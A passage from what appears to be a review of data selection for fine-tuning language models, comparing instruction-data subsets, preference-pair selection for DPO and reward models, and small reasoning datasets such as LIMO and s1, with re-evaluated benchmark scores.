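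To find out how much RDS+ depended on seeing the target tasks, the researchers replaced the target examples with prompts from Arena-Hard, which do not come from any of the seven benchmarks. The average barely fell, to 50.4. They took this as a sign that good general prompts can stand in for the real targets. But when they repeated the experiment with the newer Tulu 3 pool and Llama-3.1 8B, choosing 939,000 examples, the substitution failed:

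| Selection from the Tulu 3 pool | Average of seven tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3's own hand-built mixture | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| Balanced random | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| RDS+, shown the target tasks | 76.1 | 80.2 |
| RDS+, shown Arena-Hard prompts | 67.3 | 84.5 |

Selecting for Arena-Hard prompts produced the highest score on AlpacaEval, which uses a different kind of chat prompt, but it badly hurt reading comprehension and produced by far the lowest average. Random selection even beat the hand-built mixture on average, although its builders had aims that these seven tests may not cover. For instance, Ivison and colleagues did not measure safety.

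A bigger pool helps only if the selection method can find the right examples in it. When the pool grew from 200,000 to 5.8 million examples and the subset stayed at 10,000, the average score rose from 46.4 to 50.5 with RDS+ but fell from 38.7 to 35.8 with IFD. Random selection also did slightly worse.

### What selection costs

Developers often justify selection as a way to save computing time. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the dollar cost of selecting from each dataset and of training LLaMA 7B on the full dataset instead.

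| Dataset | AlpaGasus | IFD | DEITA | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000) | 4 | 32 | 10 | 5 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | 13 | 111 | 34 | 16 |
| FLAN (88,000) | 21 | 188 | 57 | 29 |
| Evol-Instruct (about 200,000) | 50 | 427 | 130 | 216 |

IFD always took more compute than the training it was meant to save, about seven times more for Alpaca. But the figure depends heavily on the scoring model. Diddee and Ippolito's version would take 855 minutes on eight GPUs to score Alpaca. Fu and colleagues used GPT-2 to compute IFD for a dataset of the same size in about 12 minutes on one GPU. Other methods still need a lot of compute at scale. Xia and colleagues spent five to seven days running DiverseEvol on eight GPUs, and gave up on NUGGETS because it would have needed more than 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs.

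For RDS+, simple arithmetic shows when selection pays. Ivison and colleagues estimate that a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to read a token and $6N$ to train on one. If the pool has $P$ examples, the subset has $n$, each is $L$ tokens long, and training makes two passes, the total is

$$C \approx \underbrace{2NLP}_{\text{scoring the pool}} + \underbrace{12NLn}_{\text{training}}$$

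Scoring a pool of 5.8 million examples takes nearly 100 times as much computation as training on 10,000 of them, but only three times as much as training on 326,000. A developer who wants the best model for a fixed amount of computation should therefore compare a selected 10,000 with a random sample of nearly a million. Ivison and colleagues found that, when total computation is equal, RDS+ starts to beat random selection at about 326,000 selected examples. A developer who trains many models on one subset, or scores the pool with a smaller model, would reach that point with fewer selected examples.

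### Was the full dataset a strong opponent?

Recent papers continue to report that a tenth of a dataset beats the whole. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) selected 10% each of WizardLM and Alpaca-GPT4 (Alpaca with responses from GPT-4). Their method favors examples that, when placed in a model's prompt, help it with related tasks. GPT-4.1 mini compared responses from Llama-3.1 8B trained on the Alpaca-GPT4 subset with responses from the same model trained on the full dataset. The subset-trained model's wins exceeded its losses by 21.5% of the prompts. It also scored higher on most benchmarks, including GSM8K (55.2% against 47.5%).

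Four other selection methods also beat the full datasets in all of Han and Huang's judged comparisons. These methods use different ideas of what makes an example good, so they most likely all won because of something they share, such as a shorter training run or a weak baseline. Training on a random 10% of the data would have tested this, but the main comparisons don't include it.

Training on the full dataset also gave better results sometimes. Llama-3.1 trained on all of WizardLM scored 55.4% on GSM8K, compared with 52.8% for the model trained on Han and Huang's subset. It also scored higher on length-corrected AlpacaEval, by 14.8% to 13.1%, even though the subset model had done better in the direct comparison judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

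Fu and colleagues did include a random sample. Their method, T-SHIRT, refines IFD by ignoring tokens that hardly depend on the instruction and by preferring examples whose scores stay stable under small changes. They selected 5% of Alpaca-GPT4, about 2,600 examples, and tested the resulting models on eight benchmarks. The results on one benchmark, GSM8K, were so different that the table lists them separately from the average of the other seven.

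| Training data | Llama-3.1 8B: GSM8K | Llama-3.1 8B: other seven | Qwen2.5 7B: GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B: other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 32.8 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 49.0 |
| Random 5% | 30.7 | 44.7 | 33.1 | 52.1 |
| Longest 5% | 51.3 | 46.2 | 84.6 | 52.9 |
| IFD 5% | 51.6 | 46.3 | 86.5 | 52.6 |
| T-SHIRT 5% | 53.8 | 46.8 | 87.2 | 53.3 |

On the other seven tests, training on a random 5% of the data beat training on the full dataset with both models, so the full dataset was a weak baseline. With Qwen2.5, more than two thirds of T-SHIRT's advantage over the full dataset on these tests came from just using less data.

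Alpaca and similar datasets are noisy. Zhao and colleagues list invented facts, empty responses and requests for images that a text model cannot produce among Alpaca's faults. But a random 5% has about the same proportion of bad examples as the full set, so noise alone does not explain why it did better than the full set. Training on less data also means far fewer updates to the model, which can help when fine-tuning does some harm. In Xia and colleagues' main experiments, Llama-3 and Qwen2 both scored lower on MMLU after fine-tuning than before, regardless of the data used.

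Selection appears to have mattered most on GSM8K. After training on 2,600 random examples of general advice, Qwen is more likely to have stopped writing out its steps, or to have given answers in a form that the marking program missed, than to have lost half its arithmetic ability. Choosing the longest responses avoided the problem almost as well as T-SHIRT did. Over all eight tests, T-SHIRT's lead over the longest responses was less than a point with both models.

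Some results favor selection more clearly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026), random subsets of Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4 often lost to the full datasets, while subsets chosen with the paper's gradient-based method consistently beat the random ones. These comparisons again relied on judges. Han and Huang ran one experiment with a random baseline and known answers, using 30% of a medical dataset. With their selection, Llama-3.1 averaged 50.3% on three medical tests, far above the 35.8% it averaged with a random sample but slightly below the 52.0% with the full data. The random model's 26-point deficit on MMLU's medical questions is too large to be explained by missing knowledge, since most of that knowledge would have come from pretraining. Several random samples would therefore have been a better check than one.

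The gains over the full dataset become small when the pool is larger and more varied. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) selected subsets of 70,000 and 100,000 examples from 2 million, which beat the full data by 0.7 and 0.6 points on average over four benchmarks. Getting the same result from a twentieth of the data may be useful to a developer, but differences that small do not show that the other 95% was harmful.

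Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, mixed 90,000 examples from three sources. Training Qwen2.5 3B on the full pool gave an average score of 45.4 on four reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 45.0 for a random subset and 31.3 for a subset selected by IFD. On GSM8K alone, the IFD subset scored 21% and the random subset 65%, the reverse of what Fu and colleagues had found with Alpaca-GPT4. One possible reason is that the mixed pool contains worked math problems, whose solutions are much easier to predict once the model has seen the problem. These examples would therefore get low IFD scores, so IFD would discard the examples that help with GSM8K, while a random sample would keep them in proportion.

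Wu and colleagues' own system, AutoSelection, combines several filters and averaged 49.1 with the same model. It found its combination by training and testing 15 candidates on the same four benchmarks, so some of its lead comes from fitting the tests. They also tested the chosen subsets on two sets of graph problems not used in the search. On these problems, AutoSelection beat the simple random subset by 1.7 to 4.5 points with all three of their base models, but it clearly beat the full pool with only one of them.

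## Do small preference datasets survive broader tests?

A bad example can do more damage in preference data than in instruction data, because a pair with the wrong label trains the model to avoid the better response, while a dull response in an instruction dataset only makes the model a little duller. Careful selection can therefore help more with preference data. Developers use preference pairs either to train the assistant directly or to train a reward model that scores responses, and researchers have claimed that small datasets can work for both uses.

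### Training the assistant on pairs

The most common direct method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It takes an assistant that has already had SFT, keeps a frozen copy of it for reference, and adjusts the original to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

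Here $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the term in brackets rises from 0 to 0.14 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the frozen copy before the loss levels off.

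The formula depends only on how the two probabilities change, so it rewards any difference between the responses, including style. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on 16,384 pairs in which the preferred response had three bold headings and the rejected one had two. The model wrote about 6 bold headings per response before training and 81 afterwards, putting nearly every word in bold in one published example. SFT on the same three-heading responses reduced the number to 4.4. If the preferred responses in a dataset are slightly longer or tidier than the rejected ones, DPO may therefore exaggerate that style far beyond any example in the data.

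### A tenth of UltraFeedback

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, report that a tenth of UltraFeedback, a popular collection of about 61,000 pairs, trains a better assistant than the whole collection. Their method favors pairs in which the preferred response is clearly better. It measures the gap in two ways:

- A ready-made reward model scores both responses, and the method takes the difference.
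- A small Llama model, trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, supplies the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO formula.

The method converts each gap into a probability that the label is right, then combines the two probabilities. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, the combined figure is 0.97. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, it is 0.69, so a pair on which the two measures disagree is unlikely to be selected.

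In the first experiment, Deng and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The table shows its win rates in percent, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Dataset | Random 2,000 pairs | Selected 2,000 pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (92,858 pairs) | 46.5 | 83.3 | 36.8 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (86,372) | 84.3 | 90.3 | 92.0 |
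| UltraFeedback (61,135) | 82.9 | 91.7 | 81.0 |

Selection clearly beat random choice on all three datasets and beat the full data on two. Wrong labels seem to be part of the reason. Training on the pairs that the small DPO model ranked most firmly against their labels reduced win rates to between 20% and 37%, far below those for random pairs.

The second experiment used 6,000 pairs and larger models, with 8 billion parameters. It also used a version of UltraFeedback for which a Llama assistant had written new responses. These are length-corrected AlpacaEval scores against GPT-4 Turbo.

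| Starting model and data | Before DPO | Random 10% | Selected 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 after SFT, UltraFeedback | 9.6 | 12.3 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3 Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.9 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3 after SFT, Llama responses | 9.6 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 19.9 |
| Llama-3 Instruct, Llama responses | 22.9 | 31.5 | 36.4 | 32.3 |

The selected pairs beat the random ones by 5 to 10 points. The two sets were the same size, so a shorter training run cannot explain the difference, as it might for some of the instruction-data results. The random tenth also did worse than the full data every time, so 6,000 ordinary pairs were not enough.

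The lead over the full dataset is less certain. In three of the four rows it is about 2 points or less, while each score has a margin of error of up to about 3 points, though pairing the prompts would narrow this margin somewhat. With other models, the selected tenth beat the full dataset by 8 points on Mistral 7B and 6.5 on Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 0.2 on Qwen2.5 14B. Deng and colleagues did not repeat any runs, saying that such experiments are "typically costly and relatively robust".

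Their own results give some reason to doubt that robustness. With $\beta$ lowered to 0.01, training on 3,000 selected pairs matched training on the full dataset. But in related runs with the same setting, the trained models sometimes wrote repeated or chaotic tokens, and their win rates dropped by more than 10 points. A lower learning rate or a shorter run avoided the problem.

GPT-4 judged the responses in every test behind the claim. These tests were AlpacaEval and a set of 400 prompts for each of the other two datasets. For the dialogues, GPT-4 had to choose the response that was "more helpful or harmless", so a high win rate does not show whether the model became safer or only more helpful. None of the tests had known answers. The study therefore supports the selection claim only when response quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments, and provides no evidence about knowledge, maths or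 refusals.

### What Arena-Hard missed

Feuer and colleagues ran broader tests before and after DPO. They took versions of Llama-3 8B fine-tuned on three instruction datasets and trained each version on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Each table cell gives the scores before and after DPO.

| Instruction data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
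| Tulu 2 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO more than doubled the Magpie model's Arena-Hard score but lowered its world knowledge score by about 8%. That loss is small but exceeds the margin of error, which is half a point on each knowledge score. DPO also raised the model's safety score by 5 points, a useful gain. A developer who ran only Arena-Hard would see a large improvement and miss both of these changes. The changes in instruction following are all within the margin of error of about 3.5 points.

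Before DPO, the Magpie model led the Tulu 2 model on Arena-Hard but was worse on the other three measures. After DPO, it was still worse on those three, but its Arena-Hard lead had doubled from about 14 points to 28. Model judges tend to reward style, so much of the Arena-Hard gain may come from DPO strengthening a style that the judge already scored highly.

The choice of DPO matters less than one might expect. Feuer and colleagues tried four other preference-training methods on the UltraChat model. IPO, the method with the highest Arena-Hard score (15.7), had the lowest scores for knowledge and instruction following. ORPO scored only 11.5 on Arena-Hard and kept the model's knowledge intact, but its safety score was almost 5 points below that of the model with no preference training. (The study gives two different Arena-Hard scores for that untrained model, 9.2 and 4.4, so the size of the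 gains is uncertain.)

All these runs used the same number of pairs, so they don't show how a smaller set would have done. Deng and colleagues tested the 6,000-pair subset of UltraFeedback only with a judge, and Feuer and colleagues ran their broader tests only on models trained with the full set. Running those tests on a model trained with the subset would be informative, but the result is hard to predict. Training on 6,000 pairs means far fewer updates, which might preserve more of the model's knowledge, but pairs with a large quality gap might also change its style more.

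### Weak pairs on eleven benchmarks

Preference training does not always reduce knowledge. Geng and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an open assistant built on Llama-3.1 8B. For its original preference dataset, large models wrote the responses and GPT-4o chose the better ones, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used two small Qwen2.5 models to write the responses. For each prompt, they labeled the response from the 3-billion-parameter model as preferred and the one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model as rejected, without checking which was better.

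They trained the same starting model on these pairs and compared it with the official Tülu 3 model on eleven benchmarks and six safety tests. Higher scores are better on all of them.

| Test | Before DPO | Weak pairs | Tülu 3's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
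| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Average of all eleven | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 96.2 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 90.1 | 74.7 | 79.1 |

The small lead over Tülu 3's data comes entirely from AlpacaEval, the only one of the eleven tests that relies on a judge's preference. Without it, both models average 66.1. The improvement over the starting model is more robust. Without AlpacaEval it shrinks from 6.2 points to 4.3, but it includes large gains in maths and a moderate one on MMLU. Geng and colleagues got a similar result with another starting model, OLMo-2 7B, which averaged 55.0 after training on the weak pairs and 54.8 after training on the developers' own pairs.

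The study does not identify a single reason why knowledge scores rose here but fell in Feuer and colleagues' experiments. The prompts and starting models were different, and Geng and colleagues tuned the training settings carefully for each dataset. They also kept the best of five runs with different random seeds, which raises the score a little, but Tülu 3's developers had done the same.

Both preference datasets left ordinary refusals almost unchanged, so a test of refusals alone could easily have missed that they made the model easier to jailbreak. The effect was larger for the weak pairs. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is because the larger Qwen model is itself easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. In many pairs, the preferred response may therefore have been the less safe one, even though the larger model was better at most other things.

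The weak dataset was cheap but large, with 264,806 pairs. Geng and colleagues also tried random subsets, the smallest with 100,000 pairs, and found that a subset was typically slightly better than the full set. This modestly supports the idea that more data stops helping somewhere above 100,000 pairs, but it doesn't show what would happen with 1,000 or 10,000. Few studies have changed only the number of pairs and then tested the assistant on a wide range of abilities, so there is little evidence on how much preference data an assistant needs.

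The gap in quality between preferred and rejected responses mattered more in this study. The researchers built 21 datasets of 100,000 pairs from Qwen models of different sizes and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Scores on the eleven benchmarks rose with the average gap until it reached about 0.55, then levelled off. This result fits Deng and colleagues' preference for clear-cut pairs and comes from much broader tests. However, a gap was not always enough, since pairing the largest Qwen model with the next one or two down made the assistant worse than it had been before training.

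### Reward models on newer tests

A reward model is easier to test than an assistant because it only has to score the better of two responses higher. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for this, with 2,985 pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. Models trained on small curated datasets soon did very well on it, including the Skywork-Reward models, trained on about 80,000 pairs, and a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia, trained on the human-annotated HelpSteer2 data.

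*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a harder test with new prompts from people, on which models score about 20 points lower. It has 1,865 cases, and according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the model must pick one good response out of four in most of them. That format accounts for much of the drop. Nemotron, for example, ranked 93.9% of pairs correctly on the first test and scored 76.7% on the new one. A model with 93.9% accuracy on pairs would rank the good response above all three others only 83% of the time if its errors were independent.

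*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) tested many reward models on both benchmarks and five others. One uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, and two, including JudgeBench, use answers that a program can verify. The fourth covers 49 kinds of real-world task, and the fifth, RM-Bench, includes responses with subtle errors and misleading style. The last column below shows the average across these five.

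| Reward model | Preference data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B (second version) | About 80,000 pairs | 93.1 | 71.8 | 63.8 |
| Nemotron 70B | HelpSteer2 | 93.9 | 76.7 | 66.1 |
| FsfairX (Llama-3) | About 700,000 pairs | 84.7 | 62.9 | 65.0 |
| InternLM2 20B | 2.4 million pairs | 90.2 | 56.3 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | – | 86.7 | 64.9 | 68.3 |
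| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 26 million pairs | 96.4 | 84.1 | 84.0 |

The models trained on small datasets kept their lead on RewardBench 2 but mostly lost it on other tests. Skywork-Reward beat FsfairX, which was trained on almost nine times as many pairs, by 8 points on RewardBench and 9 on RewardBench 2. On the other five tests, it was a point behind FsfairX, and its first version was level with FsfairX. Nemotron stayed slightly ahead of the models trained on more data, but it is also several times their size. GPT-4o scored well below both small-data models on RewardBench but agreed with Chatbot Arena's voters more often than either did.

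These results still count in favor of small datasets, since 80,000 curated pairs did about as well as 700,000 or 2.4 million less selective ones. But the small sets no longer looked much better than the large ones. By then, RewardBench had become a poor guide to the best models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse assistants when used in training. The leaderboard also made the approach look more widely confirmed than it was. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of its top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

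Style was a particular weakness of the reward models. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the wrong response has the better style. Skywork-Reward 8B chose correctly on 49.3% of these pairs and Nemotron on 47.8%, no better than chance. Deng and colleagues used this Skywork model to select pairs from UltraFeedback, so their method may have favored pairs in which the preferred response was better written rather than more accurate. A GPT-4 judge would be unlikely to detect this.

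### Twenty-six million pairs

Liu and colleagues started from the 80,000 Skywork pairs and gathered 40 million more from public sources. People checked some of the labels, and language models labelled more pairs, using the human decisions as examples. Reward models trained on these labelled pairs then helped filter the rest, leaving 26 million pairs.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat the first Skywork model of the same size on all seven benchmarks. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, its accuracy was 86.5%. The breakdown of RewardBench 2 shows where the small dataset had fallen short, using the first version of the older model:

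| Part of RewardBench 2 | Skywork-Reward 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 42.5 | 66.2 |
| Maths | 62.8 | 77.6 |
| Factuality | 69.9 | 84.6 |
| Safety | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Focus (staying on the topic) | 96.2 | 98.4 |

The small preference dataset was nearly enough for safety and focus, but far from enough for anything that required checking a response against the facts or the instructions.

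The new dataset differs from the old one in quality and variety as well as size, so Liu and colleagues also tested size separately, on an early version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set, while adding curated pairs steadily improved the scores. The saturation claim therefore held for uncurated preference data from the web but not for curated data. In the final version, the researchers also reversed the labels on the 14 million pairs that curation had rejected and added them to the training data, which raised the average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

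In the same experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 1.8% of the early version, about 290,000 pairs, had already passed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. This shows that the data was good, but it doesn't show that 290,000 pairs were enough, because the earlier model averaged only 73 on the six benchmarks, while the finished Skywork-Reward-V2 averaged 86.

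Liu and colleagues also examined what made the curation work. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points. Human annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4. Both gains may be noise, since different samples of pairs gave results up to 0.6 points apart. When annotators also had guidelines for each pair, the gain was 1.1 points. It reached 3.2 when they followed the full protocol, which required them to look up factual claims with a search engine and have code run before choosing.

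## Do about a thousand examples suffice for reasoning and agent tasks?

Mathematics had been the most obvious weakness of small datasets. LIMA was poor at it, and models trained on grade-school problems were still improving after thousands of worked solutions. But in early 2025, two research groups reported that training an open model on about a thousand worked solutions could make it strong at competition problems. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples (800 in a later version), and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000.

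This is a stronger claim than LIMA's, because a model can't solve an AIME problem just by adopting the right style. Ye and colleagues give two reasons why so few examples might now be enough. The first is that recent models are pretrained on far more mathematics. By their figures, Llama 3's pretraining data included 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematics, about twice the 1.8 trillion tokens in Llama 2's entire pretraining set. The second is that developers had learned to make models reason at length before answering, checking their steps and starting again when an approach fails. On this account, the knowledge is already in the model, and the examples only demonstrate how to use it over thousands of tokens of reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues give a similar explanation and compare it to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

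These tests have definite answers, so a judge's taste hardly matters. The size of the test and the starting model matter more. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematics and then fine-tuned as an assistant.

### Choosing the problems

Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems, including past AIME papers. They dropped those that a 7-billion-parameter maths model could solve in a few attempts. They then kept only problems on which much stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, had a low success rate, and balanced the topics. People and several models wrote the solutions. Ye and colleagues discarded solutions with wrong final answers, read through the others, and decided to favour those with extra detail at difficult steps, gradual explanation and frequent checking. They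 used rules and a language model to select them.

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write out its reasoning and a solution for each. After removing failed requests and badly formatted items, they threw out every question that either of two Qwen2.5 assistants could solve, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favoring questions with long reasoning, until they had 1,000 questions across 50 subjects. (They took 384 of these directly from sources they trusted.)

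The solutions did not have to be correct, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 53.6% of the final thousand as correct. If nearly half the solutions are wrong and the model still improves a great deal, it is probably learning how to work through problems more than it is learning mathematics.

### The first comparisons

The table gives the main scores from both studies, in percent. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. NuminaMath and OpenThoughts are large public datasets of problems with solutions.

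| Reported by | Training on top of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | None (the assistant as released) | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| | NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 |
| | OpenThoughts, 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 |
| | LIMO, 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | None (the assistant as released) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
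| | s1, 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| | s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| | DeepSeek's R1 distillation, 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Budget forcing is used while the model is answering. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the program blocks the stop and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. With budget forcing, s1 solved two more AIME problems.

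Ye and colleagues say that LIMO beats models trained on 100 times more data by 40.5 points, which is the gap between LIMO's average over ten tests (72.8%) and the NuminaMath model's (32.3%). But the NuminaMath model did worse than the assistant with no extra training, which averaged 49.9%. NuminaMath's solutions are ordinary step-by-step ones that lack the long self-checking in LIMO's examples, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the number of examples matters.

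OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison because DeepSeek-R1 wrote its solutions, which do contain long reasoning. LIMO scored 7 points higher on AIME, or about two problems, and 14.5 points higher on average. However, the OpenThoughts model's scores in this comparison look too low. It fell below the untrained assistant on GPQA, and on a test of elementary maths it scored 39.0% against the assistant's 56.7%. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites scores of 90.6% on MATH500 and 61.6% on GPQA for OpenThinker-32B, the OpenThoughts team's own model trained on the same 114,000 examples. Those scores are 10 and 19 points higher than Ye and colleagues' results, so something in their training run or marking seems to have lowered the OpenThoughts model's scores.

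The marking may also have helped LIMO a little. When its long responses ended in repetition, Ye and colleagues extracted the most likely final answer. They describe this only for LIMO, although they also say every model followed the same protocol.

Muennighoff and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same assistant on all 59,000 of their questions. It scored 53.3% on AIME, compared with 50.0% when trained on only the selected thousand. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 points in favor of the small set to 20 points in favor of the full set, which is too wide to call the two equal. On MATH500 the interval extends less than 3 points in either direction, which is decent evidence of equivalence, though both models score about 93% and have little room to differ. Training took 394 GPU hours on the full set and 7 on the thousand, so for this pool the small set was clearly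 the more efficient choice.

The model trained on 800,000 examples scored well above s1 on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether a model trained on a thousand examples could ever match that score.

### Repeating the AIME test

Sun and colleagues retested many of these models under one procedure, with eight attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. The earlier figures in the table come from the studies above and from results that Sun and colleagues cite.

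| Model | Reasoning examples | Earlier figure | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 16.5 and 26.7 | 14.6 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 (56.7 with budget forcing) | 35.8 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 53.8 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 64.7 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 66.0 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek's R1 distillation | 800,000 | 72.6 | 64.2 |
| OpenThinker2 | About 1 million | – | 71.7 |

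Every score fell when the evaluations were repeated, and s1's fell the most. Sun and colleagues suspect that some published scores come from a single lucky run. The two small-data results fit that explanation. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer per problem, and their score fell by 14 points even without counting budget forcing. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 answers per problem, and their score fell by 3 points.

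OpenThoughts data also went from 7 points behind LIMO in Ye and colleagues' comparison to 10 points ahead in this one. Ten points on AIME 2024 is only three problems, so that test alone can't settle which data is better. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) provides a better measurement, with eight attempts at each of 1,507 questions from five maths benchmarks. The LIMO model averaged 67.3% and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distillation averaged 72.3%. A model with only 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million examples from a later OpenThoughts collection, averaged 72.1%.

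*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reasoning score belongs to a whole system: the model, the prompt, the sampling method, the length limit and the stopping rule. Two models may differ in all of these at once. For example, s1 scored 56.7% and the untrained assistant scored 26.7%, but only s1 had budget forcing. The paper recommends that researchers report the full procedure and the compute it uses, with error estimates that match the procedure.

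Small changes to the prompt can greatly affect a model's score. Huang and Guo (2025), in *Input-Time Scaling*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on LIMO's data and then put a short description of an invented character before each test question. The model scored 61% on AIME 2024 without the description and between 40% and 63% with it, depending on the kind of character.

They also noticed that models often score 10 to 20 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, and took this as a sign that some 2024 problems had leaked into training data. Leakage is plausible, since the 2024 contest was held months before Qwen2.5 came out, but the 2025 contest may also have been harder for these models. Their LIMO-trained model dropped from 61% to 40%. With only 30 problems a year, the margin of error on that 21-point difference is about 25 points.

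### More data for harder problems

Sun and colleagues also trained their own models on between 100 and 20,000 maths problems, using only R1's correct solutions. They sorted the 30 AIME problems into four levels by how well existing models did on them: 4 easy, 10 medium, 12 hard and 4 extremely hard.

| Training examples | All 30 problems | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
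| 200 | 31.3% | 58.8% | 3.1% |
| 500 | 45.0% | 82.5% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 55.7% | 93.4% | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | 59.6% | 92.5% | 38.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.9% | 91.3% | 47.9% |
| 10,000 | 66.7% | 97.5% | 52.1% |
| 20,000 | 63.8% | 93.8% | 49.0% |

For the medium problems, a thousand examples were plenty. The effect is large, since the untrained assistant solved these problems only 14% of the time. But part of it follows from the definition, because Sun and colleagues counted a problem as medium if models trained on small datasets solved it more than half the time.

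On the hard problems, accuracy rose from 28% to 52% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Sun and colleagues describe the trend as logarithmic, with each doubling of the data adding about the same number of points, up to a ceiling of about 65%. OpenThinker2 reached that ceiling with a million examples. But accuracy leveled off earlier than they describe. Their model trained on 20,000 examples did no better than the one trained on 10,000, and OpenThinker, trained on 114,000, scored 47.9%.

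The table's results for the smallest datasets probably overstate how much data a model needs. Sun and colleagues trained on each dataset for five passes in batches of 32, so the model with 100 examples received only about 16 updates, and it scored below the untrained assistant. More passes through the same examples might have raised its score.

Their explanation for the hard problems is that long solutions give a model many chances to go wrong. If a solution has steps with independent success rates $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$, then

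$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

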